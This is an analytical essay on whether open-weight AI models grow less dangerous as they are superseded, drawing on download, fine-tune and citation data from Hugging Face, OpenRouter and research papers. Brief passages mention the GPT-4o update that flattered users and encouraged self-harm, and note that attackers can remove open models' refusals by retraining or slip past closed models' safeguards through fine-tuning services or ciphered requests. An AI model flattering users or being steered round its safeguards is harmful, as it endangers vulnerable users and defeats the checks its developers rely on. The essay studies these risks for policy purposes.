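# Whether obsolescence limits the harm of open-weight AI models that cannot be recalled

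## The argument that old models stop mattering, and the reply to it

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. But the weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), so they fit on a home hard drive. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, so the more common label, "open-source", overstates how open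 their models are.

The alternative is a hosted model, where the developer keeps the weights on its servers and users send requests through a website or a programming interface (API). The developer sees the requests, can refuse some of them, and can change the model or switch it off.

A developer who publishes a model's weights can never withdraw them, and people disagree about how much this matters. New models appear every few months, and most users switch to them. Some argue that a model hardly anyone still uses can do little harm, so the inability to withdraw it is not a serious problem. Others reply that a dangerous capability stays available to anyone who wants it, however unpopular the model has become.

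### Why nobody can take the weights back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If someone had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI recalled that in 2020 it chose to offer GPT-3 through an API partly because access to an open model "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful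 applications".

A host such as Hugging Face can delist a model, which deters many casual users, but anyone who saved the files can still use and share them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list this inability to rescind access as one of five properties that set open models apart, and note that users can share weights peer to peer over the developer's objections. Weights can also spread after a restricted release. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, and the weights leaked a week later. Because copies also cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries share.

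Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any later date but cannot close an open one. A mistaken decision to publish therefore cannot be reversed, whereas mistakenly withholding a model only delays its release.

### The argument from obsolescence

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, May 2024), which favours open release, argues that this permanence matters less with time. It lists fourteen effects of open models in the near to medium term and marks only two as negative, one being that open models "cannot be rolled back or forced to update". It concedes that anyone can use a published model indefinitely, that malicious users ignore licence changes, and that the developer cannot repair flaws found after release.

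The paper then softens this concession by arguing that as more capable models appear, older and more vulnerable ones become less attractive for malicious use, so that over time attackers "might find less utility in exploiting older models". Its reasons are that closed models often outpace open ones, and that newer models sit inside systems with better monitoring and stricter safety rules. The argument is cautiously worded and only a few sentences long. It cites evidence that closed models are ahead of open ones, but none about what attackers do.

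The remark is also limited because Eiras and colleagues were discussing models with roughly the capabilities of 2024, which they thought too weak to raise a substantial concern about catastrophe. For such models, safety mainly meant preventing toxic content, bad advice and obedience to malicious instructions. Two years later, Casper and colleagues reported that developers of closed models described their systems as approaching critical risk thresholds, with open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind. An argument that was adequate for toxic text may not hold for these more capable models.

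Put in general form, the argument has four steps.

1. Newer models take over use from older ones.
2. People who intend harm move to the newer models along with everyone else.
3. What they move to is either better guarded, so that misuse becomes harder, or at least as useful to them as the old model, so that the old model is redundant.
4. So the harm that comes from being unable to recall the old model fades.

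Eiras and colleagues supply the first two steps and the "better guarded" half of step 3. The "redundant" half comes from the idea of marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models or tools. Kapoor and colleagues treated this as the proper measure of an open model's danger. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) quantifies part of it as the delay that withholding a model would impose on each kind of actor. If an attacker can get an equally good substitute tomorrow, the old model saves them one day.

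*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes an economic version of the same argument about stolen weights. If the computing power used to train frontier models levelled off at about the amount used for GPT-4, a thief who took such weights would save only the cost of training an equivalent model. That cost has been falling by a factor of about four a year as chips and algorithms improve. At that rate, a model that took $100 million to train could be matched three years later for about $1.6 million. The reasoning also applies to weights that a developer gave away, and it supports the claim that any particular old file loses importance. But this happens because more people can afford to train an equivalent model, so it should not reassure anyone worried about the capability itself.

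### The reply from permanence

Someone who thinks permanence matters can accept step 1, that people mostly move to newer models, and still dispute steps 2 and 3. Download and usage figures describe what most people do, but a serious misuse may need only one person.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a distinction that bears on step 2, the claim that people who intend harm move with everyone else. It observes that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Similarly, it describes delisting a model as a real barrier to casual users but a weak one to people who are prepared to look for a copy elsewhere. The same plausibly applies when a model goes out of fashion. People who use whatever model is prominent move on, but someone with a particular purpose is less likely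 to.

Such a person also has reasons to prefer a model that other people have stopped using. An open-weight model runs on its owner's machine, where the developer cannot monitor it. The owner can train it to stop refusing requests, and no company can cut off access. Kapoor and colleagues list these as features of open models in general, and none of them weakens as a model ages. However, Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models, old or new, need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which keeps many would-be attackers from using them. For an attacker without those resources, a hosted model may be the practical choice. Only records of actual misuse can show how these considerations balance in practice.

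At least the "better guarded" half of step 3 has a problem that does not depend on such records. Good safeguards on a newer model give attackers a reason to avoid it. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with an old open-weight model and would have a 40% chance with a newer hosted model if it had no safeguards. If the host's safeguards stop 90% of attempts, the chance with the newer model falls to 4%, and an attacker who knows this keeps using the old one. If the safeguards stop only 50%, the chance is 20%, so the attacker switches and is twice as likely to succeed. Either way, the guarded model does not reduce the harm below what the old model already allows.

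Not everyone chooses so carefully. Some people will try a hosted chatbot because it needs no hardware, and give up when it refuses. Others will switch, succeed for a while, and lose their accounts once the host notices. The mechanism that Eiras and colleagues describe could well work for these people, who may be most of those who ever attempt misuse, but it works worst for the few who are determined. Eiras and colleagues also weaken their own case by arguing elsewhere in the paper that users can easily get round the safeguards of closed models, for instance by fine-tuning through the developer's own service or by writing requests in cipher. If that is right, an attacker who moves to the newer model meets little resistance and has a better tool.

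The "redundant" half of step 3 is sounder, but it isn't enough to establish step 4. If a newer open-weight model does everything the old one did and is just as easy to obtain, deleting every copy of the old model would achieve nothing, so the old model's permanence adds no harm. But the harm continues through the newer model, which nobody can recall either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that each release may add an acceptable amount of risk compared with what was already available, while the total risk grows substantially over a series of releases.

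The reply has a weak point as well. Irreversibility prolongs a harm without showing that one exists, so it matters only if open models add to the risk from closed models or tools such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to bioweapons, and found that in most cases earlier studies had not clearly assessed this added risk. Their survey dates from February 2024, though, and they expected the answer to change as capabilities and defences did. A finding that a model is harmless at release may not hold either. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, and CNAS (2024), a security think tank in Washington, both told the US government that later techniques can bring out abilities that nobody had noticed when a model's weights were published.

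### Three meanings of "obsolete"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "obsolete." People use it for a model that has become less popular, one that is less capable than the best available, or one that can no longer do what they feared. These conditions can occur separately, and only the last one ends the harm.

A model's share of all downloads can fall from 50% to 1% because people choose other models, while its own files stay the same. If the whole field is growing fast enough, the number of people running the model can rise even as its share falls. People also still download many superseded models.

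An open model keeps its abilities when newer models surpass it, but the gap gives some protection. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a critical commentary, describes an unspoken consensus among AI firms to open models that are behind the frontier and keep the most capable ones closed. That policy treats distance from the frontier as a sign of safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones. It concludes that if the closed models are trustworthy, they will have that long to warn of a hostile open-weight system and prepare for it. The essay finds human misuse more troubling and does not rely on the lead to contain it, expecting governments instead to ban open weights after the first serious harm. This distinction is reasonable because a lead protects against harm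 that depends on outdoing the defenders, such as finding software flaws before they do. It does not protect against harm that requires only a certain level of capability, such as giving someone correct instructions for making a toxin, which remain correct when a better model comes out.

A model becomes unable to do a harm when something outside it changes, for example when software makers patch the flaws it can find, or companies that synthesise DNA screen orders well enough to stop people acting on its advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists many such measures but says there is little concrete evidence yet of how well they work against harms from AI. Until they work, an old model remains as dangerous as it was. A forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, gives one writer's guess that models able to contribute to pandemics might cause about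 100,000 expected deaths a year, or 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars of damage at 1 to 10 million dollars a life. The post allows that releasing such models might also lower the risk of an AI takeover. Its estimate is for a level of capability, so publishing a stronger model next year would not reduce it.

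## How quickly newer models take over attention and new use

Researchers can test step 1 of the argument, that newer models take over use from older ones, because people leave public traces when they build on a model, discuss it or use it in a published study. In almost every count of these traces, activity climbs soon after release, peaks, and falls as newer models appear. This takes from a few weeks to several years, depending on what the researchers counted.

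### New uptake dries up while the total stays

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, describe the pattern for fine-tunes, the new models that people make by training a released one further on their own data. They counted, month by month, how many fine-tunes of each base model people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They then fitted a formula that Wang, Song and Barabási devised in 2013 for citations of scientific papers. A paper usually collects citations quickly at first and more slowly later, and Bhandari and colleagues expected open-weight models to collect fine-tunes in the same way. In their version, the total number of fine-tunes t months after release is

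c(t) = m × [exp(f × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1]

Here exp(x) is e raised to the power x, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input increases. The constant m only sets the scale, and Bhandari and colleagues fix it at 1. The other three numbers differ from model to model.

- Immediacy (μ) sets how soon uptake comes. The exponent reaches half its final value after e^μ months, so a lower μ means an earlier rush.
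- Longevity (σ) sets how far uptake spreads out over time. A model with a small σ gets a short burst of interest, and one with a large σ keeps gaining fine-tunes slowly for much longer.
- Relative fitness (f) is the model's appeal compared with other models. It fixes the final total, because Φ ends up close to 1 and c therefore approaches e^f − 1.

For a model with f = 5, σ = 0.8 and μ = 0.69, the formula gives about 96 fine-tunes in the first six months, 42 in the next six, 8 in the second year, and fewer than one in all the years after that. Because c counts every fine-tune ever uploaded, the total settles at 147 and stays there even after the model stops attracting new developers.

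This curve fits most of the models in the data reasonably well, and for most of them the fitted μ is close to zero and σ is around 0.1. Taken literally, those values mean that nearly all of a typical model's fine-tunes arrive within about six weeks, but the counts are monthly, so the exact timing is unreliable. Most base models also attract very few fine-tunes, and 52 of the 4,121 in the data account for 80% of the total.

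This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula can only describe uptake that levels off. A good fit shows that the record so far is consistent with uptake coming to an end, but a model that found a second audience three years after release would fit badly. A minority of models did fit badly, because sudden jumps in uptake pushed the fitted numbers to absurd sizes, with f as high as ten million. Bhandari and colleagues also found that some models, such as IBM's, had little or no uptake in their early months but drew significant interest later.

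The curve is also poor at prediction. Bhandari and colleagues applied it to downloads of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. From the first 20 days of data, they forecast 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. In May 2026, sixteen months after the release, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) put the total at 24.8 million, so the forecast was more than fifty times too high. It is hard to tell from twenty days of steep growth where growth will stop. The formula is best used to describe what has usually happened, which is that new adoptions dwindle while the total of past adoptions does not shrink.

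### How long researchers keep using a model

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trişović, 2026) measured use in research, where the record goes back further. It covers 108,514 papers that cite any of 62 language models. Because a paper may cite an old model as history without running it, Trişović had GPT-4.1-mini read each citing sentence in context and judge whether the paper only mentioned the model, used it as it was, or trained it further. The last two count as adoption, but only when the model was part of the method that produced the result, so using a chatbot to polish the text does not qualify. By this test, 22,504 of the papers had adopted a model.

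On sentences labelled by hand, the classifier wrongly marked 6% as adoptions and found only 57.6% of the real ones. Missing real adoptions lowers every model's count without necessarily changing the shape of its curve. False adoptions are more serious because background mentions far outnumber real uses. Trišović calculates that wrongly marking 5% of background mentions as adoptions would inflate the adoption count by about 54%. The study corrects for this by estimating how often a paper with a given number of citing sentences would count as an adopter by accident.

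Trišović then defines a model's time to peak as its age in the year when the most papers adopt it, and its lifespan as the unbroken period around that peak in which yearly adoptions stay at or above half the peak value. If 200 papers adopted a model in its best year, its lifespan would run for as long as at least 100 papers a year kept adopting it. Trišović calculated both quantities by fitting a parabola to each model's yearly counts.

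Adoption rose, peaked and declined for 57 of the 62 models. On average, models released in later years peaked sooner.

| Release year | Models | Years of data | Age at peak (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 7 | 4.0 |
| 2020 | 6 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | 6 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 19 | 3 | 1.5 |

Across individual models, each later release year is associated with a time to peak about 27% shorter and a lifespan about 23% shorter. At that rate, a model from 2023 would stay above half its peak for roughly a third as long as one from 2019. The result hardly changes if the lifespan threshold is 30% or 70% of the peak instead of half, if the analysis controls for model size, or if it counts each family of models, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, only once.

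This is the most useful evidence on step 1 of the argument from obsolescence because it covers actual use over several years. The decline after the peak looks well supported for the older models, but the claim that lifespans are shrinking looks less certain. In every row of the table, the estimated peak falls near the middle of the years with data. Adding the peak age to the release year puts all five peaks between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024. Steadily shortening lifespans would produce this pattern, but so would a single disruption. Many new models followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If they displaced all the older models at about the same time, the most recent of the older models would have peaked at the youngest age.

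Trišović tests for part of this problem by leaving out models with short records. With at least three years of data per model, time to peak falls by 23.5% a year instead of 27%, and with at least four years it falls by 18%. The effect remains statistically strong, but the four-year estimate is a third smaller than the original. The 2023 releases have only three yearly points, and a parabola can pass exactly through any three points, so Trišović advises caution about that row. A parabola also falls as steeply as it rises and then reaches zero, so it cannot represent a small group of people who keep using a model for years. That group matters most to anyone worried about permanence.

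Trišović reports that openness matters only marginally once release year, size, architecture and type of training are taken into account. The evidence is too thin to support this, because only two of the 55 models in the subgroup comparison were closed. The study therefore cannot show whether open weights prolong a model's use. It does show that open-weight models go through the cycle of rise and decline, because nearly all the models in it are open.

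Trišović states other limits, which mostly concern what citations miss. The database favours papers that are in English and free to read. Researchers also stop citing a model once it becomes a standard part of their tools, so the measured lifespan of older models is too short. The data do not show why adoption falls. Displacement by better models is the natural explanation, but changes in the size of research fields and in citation habits also affect the counts.

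Trišović also points out that the permanence of open weights helps science, because researchers can repeat an old experiment long after others have stopped adopting the model.

### Discussion moves on within weeks

Hugging Face (2026), in a review of activity on its own site, reports that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. This figure measures how long people talk about a model, not how long they use it. It comes from *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025), which studied whether lasting communities form around models as they do around open-source software.

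They gathered the records of all 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024. For each one, they collected the comments and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a model's files or documentation, from the "Community" tab on its page. Only 94,997 models, or 8.5%, had any. The average period of activity was 43.49 days, and an average of just under two people took part.

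Choksi and colleagues' decay curve includes only models with at least 100 days of activity, aligned by the week of their first comment. Comments surge at first, drop steeply over about 50 days, and then stay low. Since the filter removes models that people discussed only briefly, the drop is steep even among the models that held attention longest. It is also steeper for popular models. Nearly all communities of more than 100 people declined markedly over time, whereas popular software projects tend to keep their contributors.

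People who leave a model usually go to the next release. Choksi and colleagues followed models tagged MLX, meaning they are suited to Apple's computers, and found that comments moved from each new model to its successor, with very little activity staying with any one model. They saw similar movement among models for finance, role-playing and adult content. The site as a whole had nearly nine times as many comments in the last three months of the data as in the first three.

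None of this measures use. Many of the comments come from people who have hit a technical problem while trying to run a new model on their own computer. Others ask about licences or how to get access. Someone who has solved the problem has no reason to post again, and may run the model every day for years without appearing in these data. The six-week figure is therefore much weaker evidence about step 1 than Trišović's lifespans are. It is good evidence that public attention is short-lived, which probably matters most for people who use whatever model is prominent.

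A few models do keep a community. Choksi and colleagues ranked models by the number of people who took part each week, summed over all weeks. The top of the list included the language model BLOOM, the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4 and the speech recogniser Whisper-large-v2. It also included Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral that an individual had uploaded to the site. People kept discussing Miqu for longer than almost any model that its developer had chosen to publish.

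### How fast the leaders change

Another way to test step 1 is to look at which models people choose at a given moment. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 open language models and use data on two kinds of choice. One is inference, or running a model to get answers. Their inference figures come from OpenRouter, a service through which software can send requests to many hosted models. OpenRouter counts use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

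Turnover on OpenRouter is very fast. Models from Meta, which makes Llama, processed 37.4% of open-model tokens in January 2025 and none by August. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 accounted for as much as 75.6% in June 2025, but the company's share had fallen to 31.1% by January 2026. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the tokens the following month.

OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on only the ten most-used open models each month, so Meta's recorded share of zero means only that none of its models ranked in the top ten. If the tenth model had 2% of the tokens, Meta could have had four models with 1.5% each and still not appear. The data also cover only requests sent through OpenRouter, which leaves out models that people run on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing a name in their software, so they probably move faster than most users.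 Even so, a fall from first place to below tenth in seven months is large and fits step 1 well.

Developers also choose which model to build on. Lambert and Brand count derivatives on Hugging Face, mainly fine-tunes, and report what share of each month's new ones were built on each organisation's models. Mistral's share reached 57% in December 2023. Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. The share built on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

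Llama's share of new derivatives has so far levelled off, staying at about 10% from May 2025 to March 2026, although Meta released few models in that time. Google's Gemma family also held about 10%, and no other family except Qwen came close to either. Developers who have data, training code and experience that suit Llama have a reason to stay with it, which may be why its share of new derivatives did not collapse as its share of OpenRouter tokens did. The count includes only derivatives that have more than five downloads and whose makers name the parent model in a standard tag. It excludes copies repackaged to run on personal computers.

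These shares are counted by organisation, so an organisation's share can hold steady while its users move from one of its models to the next. Hugging Face credits DeepSeek's successive releases (V3, R1, then V3.2) with keeping it competitive, and observes that organisations that stop improving their models tend to lose share quickly.

Lambert and Brand also compare individual models by dividing a model's total downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class the same number of days after release. MiniMax M2.1 had 4.16 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model after 7 days but 0.78 times as many after 90, the rapid fade that step 1 predicts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many after a week and 20 times as many after six months. A few models keep attracting new users at an exceptional rate well after launch, and an average curve does not show them.

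Older data show similar turnover among individual models. In *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) listed the thousand most-downloaded models on the site at four dates between June 2022 and April 2024. About half of the list changed from one date to the next, and 2,535 different models appeared on it at least once. The corresponding number for NPM, the main registry of JavaScript packages, was 1,127, where 1,000 would mean the list never changed. Jones and colleagues conclude that models have a shorter life than ordinary software packages.

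In their lists, a noticeable number of models dropped out of the top thousand and later came back. A model that returns was not obsolete when it left. Some of these returns may be errors, though, because the snapshots came from datasets of very different coverage. The two earliest drew on collections of about 10,000 and 16,000 models, against more than 280,000 for the third, so a popular model could be missing from one list because nobody had collected it. Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, have since assembled the weekly download history of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, which someone could use to repeat the count without gaps.

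Turnover among the most popular models affects a large part of all activity because use is concentrated in a few of them. According to Hugging Face, the 200 most popular of its more than two million models receive 49.6% of all downloads.

### What a share or a peak leaves out

Trišović divides a model's adoptions in a given year by its adoptions in its best year, and Lambert and Brand divide an organisation's tokens or derivatives by the total for all organisations. These fractions are good for comparing models of different popularity, but they are little help in estimating how many people still use a given model.

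Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44% to 11%, but the number of new Llama derivatives may still have grown. If the monthly total of new derivatives had grown eightfold over the same period, developers would be making twice as many from Llama as they did at its peak. Only absolute counts can show whether the number grew.

A half-peak lifespan can mislead in a similar way. Suppose 2,000 papers adopted one model in its peak year and 500 adopt it now, while adoptions of another model have fallen from 40 to 30. By Trišović's definition, the first model is past its lifespan and the second is not, although more than sixteen times as many papers now adopt the first. Trišović acknowledges that an absolute measure, such as the number of years in which at least a fixed number of papers adopt a model, could lead to different conclusions.

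The records also capture new activity better than continued use. Uploading a fine-tune, posting a question or publishing a paper creates an entry, but running a model already saved on disk does not. Lambert and Brand note that a large deployment can appear as a single download if its operator copies the model from Hugging Face once and never returns.

How reassuring this pattern is also depends on which users an attacker resembles. OpenRouter customers abandoned Llama within months, while researchers' use of a model typically took one and a half to four years to peak. Someone who has spent weeks removing a model's safeguards and adapting it to a particular purpose is probably more like a researcher, because switching would mean repeating much of that work. This is a guess about motives, and it cannot be checked with these counts, which combine thousands of users without recording what any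 of them wanted the model for.

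## How much superseded models are still downloaded and run

Hugging Face's download counts show that some superseded models still get millions of downloads a month. Meta's Llama family gained about 152 million downloads in the six months after Alibaba's Qwen overtook it. But Hugging Face counts a request for one small file as a download, and much of the traffic comes from automated software.

### What Hugging Face counts as a download

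According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site measures a model's downloads by counting requests for a single file, by default config.json, a short description of the model's structure. The weights of a large model are split across many files, so counting every file would record one person's download as dozens.

Every request for that file counts as a download, including a HEAD request, which asks the server about a file without fetching it. A program that only checks for a newer version of a model already on disk can therefore add to the count. The rule differs for GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file for use on personal computers. The site counts every GGUF file, so downloading a folder of ten GGUF versions adds ten to the count.

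Hugging Face's download figures count repeat downloads by the same user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*, and automated software constantly repeats its requests. Programmers run automated tests whenever they change their code, and a test may download a small model each time. For example, *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that tests for vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, keep downloading OPT-125M, a tiny model that few people use. Lambert and Brand expect repeated downloads to inflate the figures most for small models. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* that some people also download a model repeatedly to raise its count.

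Hugging Face's all-time download counts can go down. In June 2026 a user reported in a forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), that the count for Qwen3.5-4B had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. A reply called this a known issue that the team was working on. A difference of a few percent between two totals therefore means little.

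Download counts also miss much of the use. Some large deployments appear as a single download, and Lambert and Brand point out that the counts leave out other sites, such as ModelScope, and cloud companies that keep their own copies. Downloads of a repackaged model are counted on the repackager's page. An account called lmstudio-community, which publishes other developers' models in formats for desktop use, received 16.4% of the downloads that *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes to models created in the year to August 2025.

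Download counts are too high for small models used in automated tests and too low for models that people keep and run themselves, so these errors do not cancel out. Lambert and Brand defend downloads as a measure because the other usage data available to them show the same trends. The data agree on Qwen's rise but much less on Llama, which was still being downloaded after it declined on OpenRouter.

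*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses a better count from Hugging Face's internal records, which allows at most one download per user per model per day, so a test that runs a thousand times in a day counts once, but someone who returns every day still counts every day. Even so, the paper found a disproportionate number of downloads for models from before 2023 and attributed many of them to outdated software that loads a model without using it. Its main analysis therefore excludes downloads made more than a year after a model's creation.

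This filter suits the paper's purpose of showing who leads at a given time, but it excludes the downloads that matter most for judging permanence. The paper justifies the one-year limit partly on the grounds that better or more efficient versions usually appear well within a year. This assumption is close to step 1 of the argument from obsolescence, that newer models take over use, so the filtered results can't be used as evidence for that step.

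### Downloads and the copies people already hold

Monthly download counts show new requests for a model. The installed base, meaning the copies people hold at a given moment, can stay large long after downloads have all but stopped.

Suppose people make 100,000 copies of a model in its first month and half as many each month after that, and that 5% of holders delete their copy each month. In the thirteenth month, people make only about 24 new copies, but about 114,000 copies still exist, more than at the end of the first month. If 30% of holders deleted their copy each month, about 4,800 would remain.

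The rates in this example are invented, and download data can't supply real ones because Hugging Face has no record of when users delete their copies. The example does show that a decline in downloads is a poor guide to how many copies remain in users' hands unless the deletion rate is also known. An old model takes up only disk space, so there is no strong reason to expect users to delete it quickly.

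Delisting a model reduces only new downloads, so it may come too late to prevent most of the harm from an old model that people have already copied widely.

### Llama after Qwen overtook it

Lambert and Brand report that cumulative downloads of the Qwen model family rose from 325.4 million in September 2025 to 942.1 million by March 2026, while those of the Llama family rose from 323.7 million to 476.0 million.

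| | September 2025 | March 2026 | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 325.4 million | 942.1 million | 616.7 million |
| Llama | 323.7 million | 476.0 million | 152.3 million |
| Llama's part of the two together | 50% | 34% | 20% |

Llama received only one in five of the downloads that the two families gained in those six months, but it was still receiving about 25 million downloads a month.

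Lambert and Brand do not report Llama's total for March 2025, but they put the combined total for all American developers at 177 million downloads that month. Llama had at most that many, so it gained at least 147 million between March and September 2025. The 152 million it gained afterwards could be a small rise or a moderate fall. If the pace had halved, Llama would have gained about 305 million in the earlier period, starting from only 19 million in March 2025. That is implausible, since they describe Meta as the leader in all-time downloads in the first quarter of that year. Llama's downloads therefore probably held up reasonably well after Qwen overtook it.

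The data may slightly overstate Llama's staying power. The series leaves out anomalous daily spikes up to 10 July 2025 but includes them from August 2025, so the later six months are more likely to contain bursts of automated requests.

Most of these downloads went to superseded models. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the only Llama models in Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most-downloaded models in each size class are from versions 2, 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published at the start of 2026, reports that Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western models in recent months, although Meta no longer updated or supported them. Interconnects is Lambert's newsletter and uses the same data, so this is not an independent finding.

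Llama's use collapsed on OpenRouter while its downloads on Hugging Face held steady. People who run a small Llama model at home or have built one into a product may switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, because they have to test and install a replacement. Software repeatedly fetching the same files may also account for a large part of the 152 million downloads. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the public counts don't show how much each contributes.

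### Are old chat models still gaining downloads?

Some older models have high lifetime download totals. Lambert and Brand count 152.4 million downloads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from July 2024, by 23 May 2026, the most of any model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, from 2023, was fifth in that size class with 58.7 million, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, also from 2023, was ninth with 31.2 million. Models of that size account for about a third of all the downloads they track.

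However, lifetime totals favour old models, which have had longer to collect downloads. A fairer test is whether a model is still downloaded at its usual rate. The next table compares each model's downloads in the 30 days to mid-June 2026, as listed by Hugging Face, with its monthly average since release, calculated from Lambert and Brand's totals.

| Model | Released | Lifetime downloads, May 2026 | Average per month | Past 30 days, June 2026 |
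|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | April 2024 | 42.0 million | 1.7 million | 1.0 million |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | September 2024 | 133.8 million | 6.7 million | 8.8 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 24.8 million | 1.5 million | 4.7 million |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 63.0 million | 4.9 million | 9.2 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 68.3 million | 7.1 million | 4.9 million |

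Llama 3 8B Instruct, the oldest, was still at about 60% of its average after Meta had released several newer versions. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct was above its average 21 months after release, although Alibaba had since published Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. DeepSeek-R1 was at three times its average.

DeepSeek R1 has 685 billion parameters and needs a server with several hundred gigabytes of memory, so its 4.7 million requests in a month cannot all be new installations. The averages may also be too low, because Lambert and Brand's filter removed spikes from the period that includes R1's launch. Downloads of all models have grown fast, so a model could keep up its monthly number while its share of downloads fell. The table supports only the conclusion that several popular chat models still received requests after one or two years. The fine-tunes described in the previous section behave differently, because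 uploading a fine-tune takes deliberate work, unlike repeating a download.

Praas and colleagues, writing for the data site AI World in December 2025, report larger numbers, with more than 750 million downloads of Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters during 2025 and more than 500 million of Llama 3.1 and 3.2. These numbers cannot be reconciled with those of Lambert and Brand, whose total for all Llama models since November 2023 had reached only 476 million by March 2026.

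Part of the difference comes from method. Praas and colleagues use raw public counts, including repeat downloads, whereas Lambert and Brand remove anomalous spikes for most of 2025. Praas and colleagues also count downloads only up to a year after each model's release, which should lower their figures because it excludes everything Llama 3.1 received after July 2025. Filtering may not explain the whole gap, since the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models in Lambert and Brand's lists total only about 380 million lifetime downloads by May 2026, though the lists omit less popular versions. Comparing figures within one source is safer than combining the two. In both sources, models released in 2024 were still among the most downloaded in 2025.

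### The most-downloaded old models are mostly not chat models

Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026) covers activity on the site from January to August. According to The AI Wire's summary, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), none of the 25 most-downloaded models came out in 2026, and 13 date from 2022. Some of those 13 may be older, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* notes that Hugging Face did not record models' creation dates before 2022. Only one of the 25 was also among the 25 most-liked models. Large new models attract likes in the weeks after release, whereas people keep downloading small, old models for years.

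These downloads are weaker evidence against step 1 than they appear, because what the models do makes them a poor guide to misuse. The best-known is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which received 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about ten times what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had received since its release. It is an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. It cannot write a phishing message or answer a question about toxins. Someone could use it to search stolen documents, but ordinary search software would do much of that too.

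MiniLM's downloads also show how much automation can inflate a count. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which counted each user at most once a day, found 2.2 billion downloads in total over more than five years. MiniLM, a small embedding model, reached 70% of that figure in seven months of raw counting. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) attributes the continued use of such models to their role in production systems, where they run continuously inside search tools and other applications. Operators have no reason to replace a part that works. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* also noted that compact encoders like MiniLM were popular among the 3,000 models with the most downloads over the previous 30 days.

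According to theCUBE Research, among models that state their size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%. The open models closest to the frontier, which therefore cause the most concern about serious misuse, mostly have more than 100 billion parameters. Their downloads are a tiny part of the total whether they are new or old, so almost nothing about them can be inferred from the total.

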